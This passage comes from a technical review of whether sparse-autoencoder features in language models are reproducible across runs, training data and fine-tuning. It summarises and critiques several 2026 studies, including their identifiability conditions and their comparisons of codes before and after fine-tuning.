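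The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts it found leave out much of a typical feature. Related directions also overlap, and a method that extracts common components will find them whether or not the language model uses them separately. A model might retrieve facts about Einstein using the whole direction and never use the "Germany" part on its own. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing one that suits the task.

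### More data and crowded neighbours

More training data makes features more reproducible, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well with far less data than it needs for reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the table shows how many features had the same counterpart in the encoder and decoder pairings, and how many of those also passed the 0.7 threshold.

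| SAE type | Tokens | Same counterpart in both pairings | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Matching a feature to a counterpart in another dictionary is weak evidence that the two represent the same thing. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature trained on less data responded to medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. The study varied the amount of data but not the seed, and two of its three example pairs occupy the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights, so many of the pairings may reflect a common starting point. Runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

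Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same features as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that training approaches the best solution and that all the best solutions have the same features. Experiments with different random seeds cast doubt on these assumptions. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

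Researchers with only one training run can still estimate which features would reappear in another. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured a feature's crowding as its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in placing directions. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M with k = 64, crowding distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency. Six such statistics together reached 0.87.

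A feature in a crowded region might have a match only because more directions there fall within the threshold. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared when matched features fired. The values of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the next-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so these matches seem to be the same feature.

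Directions can lie in a small subspace without being close neighbours, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the account of unstable features in shared subspaces. In the example of the plane, the three directions of run A are 120° apart. Crowded, stable features might be the many narrow features into which an SAE repeatedly splits a common concept, but Lim and colleagues did not test this. They also excluded features that reappeared in only some runs, which made their classifier's task easier.

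### Why matching directions do not guarantee matching codes

Even if two SAEs learn the same dictionary, they may use it differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore require agreement on both the directions and the codes. Let D and D′ be the decoder matrices of two independently trained SAEs, and let f(x) and f′(x) be their codes for an activation x. The SAEs are nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some reordering Π of the features (with changes of sign allowed) gives

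‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z

for almost every x, where both tolerances are small. The definition concerns only whether runs agree with each other, so researchers can test it without knowing the model's true concepts.

Two SAEs can learn the same directions and still explain an activation with different features. Suppose both have a two-dimensional dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). One could encode the activation (1, 1) as (1, 1, 0, 0) and the other as (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75). Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, up to rounding, and have two active features but share none. The SAEs would still get a perfect score for matching directions. Nelson and colleagues prove a general version using a dictionary built for the purpose, so their theorem shows that the problem is possible but not that trained SAEs have it.

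Their condition on the dictionary rules out such cases. Take any two inputs and the features active on either of them. For every vector u that uses only those features, the dictionary must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖u‖² ≤ ‖Du‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖u‖²,

with δ well below 1. In other words, decoding must roughly preserve lengths. The classical version of this condition covers every possible combination of features, which is far too many to check. The relaxed version covers only combinations that occur in the data.

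If two codes z and z′ both reconstruct an activation to within ε, then D(z − z′) has a length of at most 2ε. When the condition covers the features in both codes, it follows that

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ).

If reconstruction is perfect, the codes must be identical. In the example above, the difference between the codes is nonzero but decodes to zero, so the dictionary fails the condition for any δ below 1.

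To prove that the directions agree as well, Nelson and colleagues also assume that features occur in varied enough combinations and take varied enough values. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof checker, they found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it.

They tested three changes to TopK SAEs: letting feature values be negative, adding a penalty for violating the condition, and replacing the single-step encoder with one that refines the code in several steps. On artificial data, combining all three made separate runs agree almost perfectly. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and k = 40.

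| SAE | Similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active features | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative values | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With negative values and the penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With all three changes | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

An overlap of 0.40 means two runs agree on about 23 of the 40 active features, and 0.63 means they agree on about 31. Allowing negative values increased agreement the most, although a feature that can take either sign may need two descriptions. Adding the penalty then reduced agreement on this model, though it raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59 on an image model. The multi-step encoder gave the best reconstructions but the least agreement.

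The theory gives little assurance here, partly because of reconstruction error. On activations of length one, a squared error of 0.166 gives an ε of about 0.41, so even with δ = 0, the bound would allow two codes to differ by 0.81. Nelson and colleagues suspect the main remaining obstacle is that training fails to find the best solution.

### Using a base model's SAE after fine-tuning

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers often apply one trained on the original model to its fine-tuned versions. This also lets them compare the original and fine-tuned models feature by feature, if the features keep their meaning.

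Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared activations and codes on the same texts before and after. After training on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to the originals, but the codes, from an SAE with 262,000 features, had a similarity of only 0.557 (according to the paper's results table; its introduction gives 0.509). In an early layer, the similarity was 0.996 for activations and 0.874 for codes.

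Chopra concludes that the SAE reveals a change hidden in the activations. This could be right, because activations with a cosine similarity of 0.960 can differ more than one might expect. Two unit vectors with that similarity are 0.28 apart. Activations may also contain a large component that is the same for every text. If an unchanged component made up 90% of the squared length, the rest would have a similarity of only (0.96 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.6, about the same as the codes.

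On the other reading, the SAE magnifies a small shift. These SAEs use JumpReLU, so a small shift can make features near their thresholds jump in value. Fine-tuning may also move activations away from those the SAE was trained on, so the codes describe them less accurately. Chopra argues that any change in the codes must reflect a real change in the model because the SAE is frozen. This is true, but the size of the change in the codes doesn't necessarily show how much the model changed.

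A researcher could separate the two readings by shifting the original activations by the same distance in other directions and measuring how much the codes change. Rescaled differences between the activations of unrelated texts would be better shifts than random vectors, for the reasons given in the section on continuity. If these shifts also reduced the similarity of the codes to about 0.56, the drop would reflect the SAE's general sensitivity. If the similarity stayed much higher, fine-tuning would have moved the activations in directions to which the features are especially sensitive. The researcher should also measure the reconstruction error on the fine-tuned model and subtract the average activation before computing similarities. Chopra reports none of these controls.

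Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly affects early layers, but the evidence for this is weaker. Chopra counts 30 disrupted features in the early layer and 10 in the late one. The method selects ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect three directions in the early layer and one in the late layer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a fixed SAE in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and found that 100 of the SAE's 28,672 features accounted for 25% of the total change in the codes. Removing the features that had changed most quickly reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics, while removing random features had little effect. The random features are a weak control, since most of them are probably inactive on mathematics problems.

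Zhang and colleagues also partly predicted the changes without fine-tuning. They put worked solutions in the prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. A score based on the predicted features correlated at more than 0.7 with how much performance changed in different subjects. That correlation may be too high, because they chose subjects with especially large and especially small changes.

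They assumed, based on earlier research, that features usually keep their meaning after fine-tuning, and did not test this. Their results suggest that the features remained useful for locating a change, which is less demanding than keeping the whole code intact. OpenAI's persona features also came from one SAE and were useful both before and after fine-tuning. So the low similarity of Chopra's codes doesn't rule out reusing an SAE. But before relying on a particular feature, a researcher should test its description and effect again on the fine-tuned model.

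### Do usable coordinates have to be unique?

An SAE can be useful even if another training run would have divided the activations differently. Suppose removing a "disappointment" direction lowers the model's score for "negative" by 2 points. That result holds even if no other SAE learns the direction, because it depends on the model and the edit. Paulo and Belrose therefore treat SAE features as a pragmatically useful way to divide up activations rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

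Two SAEs can give different explanations that are both correct if the explanations are translations of each other. In the example of the plane, both runs correctly describe the same activation, one with a single feature and the other with two. Nelson and colleagues argue that two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms can't both be correct, so agreement between runs is a minimum requirement for finding the true mechanism. That requirement is too strict for cases like the plane.

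But in that example, a researcher using run A might report that one component caused the model's answer, while a researcher using run B might report two. The number of components depends on the dictionary, so neither count is a fact about the model. Similarly, when a third of a run's features appear in none of eight other runs, not finding a "deception" feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

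A claim to have found the mechanism should therefore hold in more than one dictionary. The researcher can look in a second SAE for a small group of features that together reconstruct the "disappointment" direction, then remove that group's contribution from the same reviews. If the score for "negative" again falls by about 2 points, the claim no longer depends on how one run divided up the activations. If the effect differs, the two explanations lead to conflicting predictions, and the researcher needs more experiments to choose between them.
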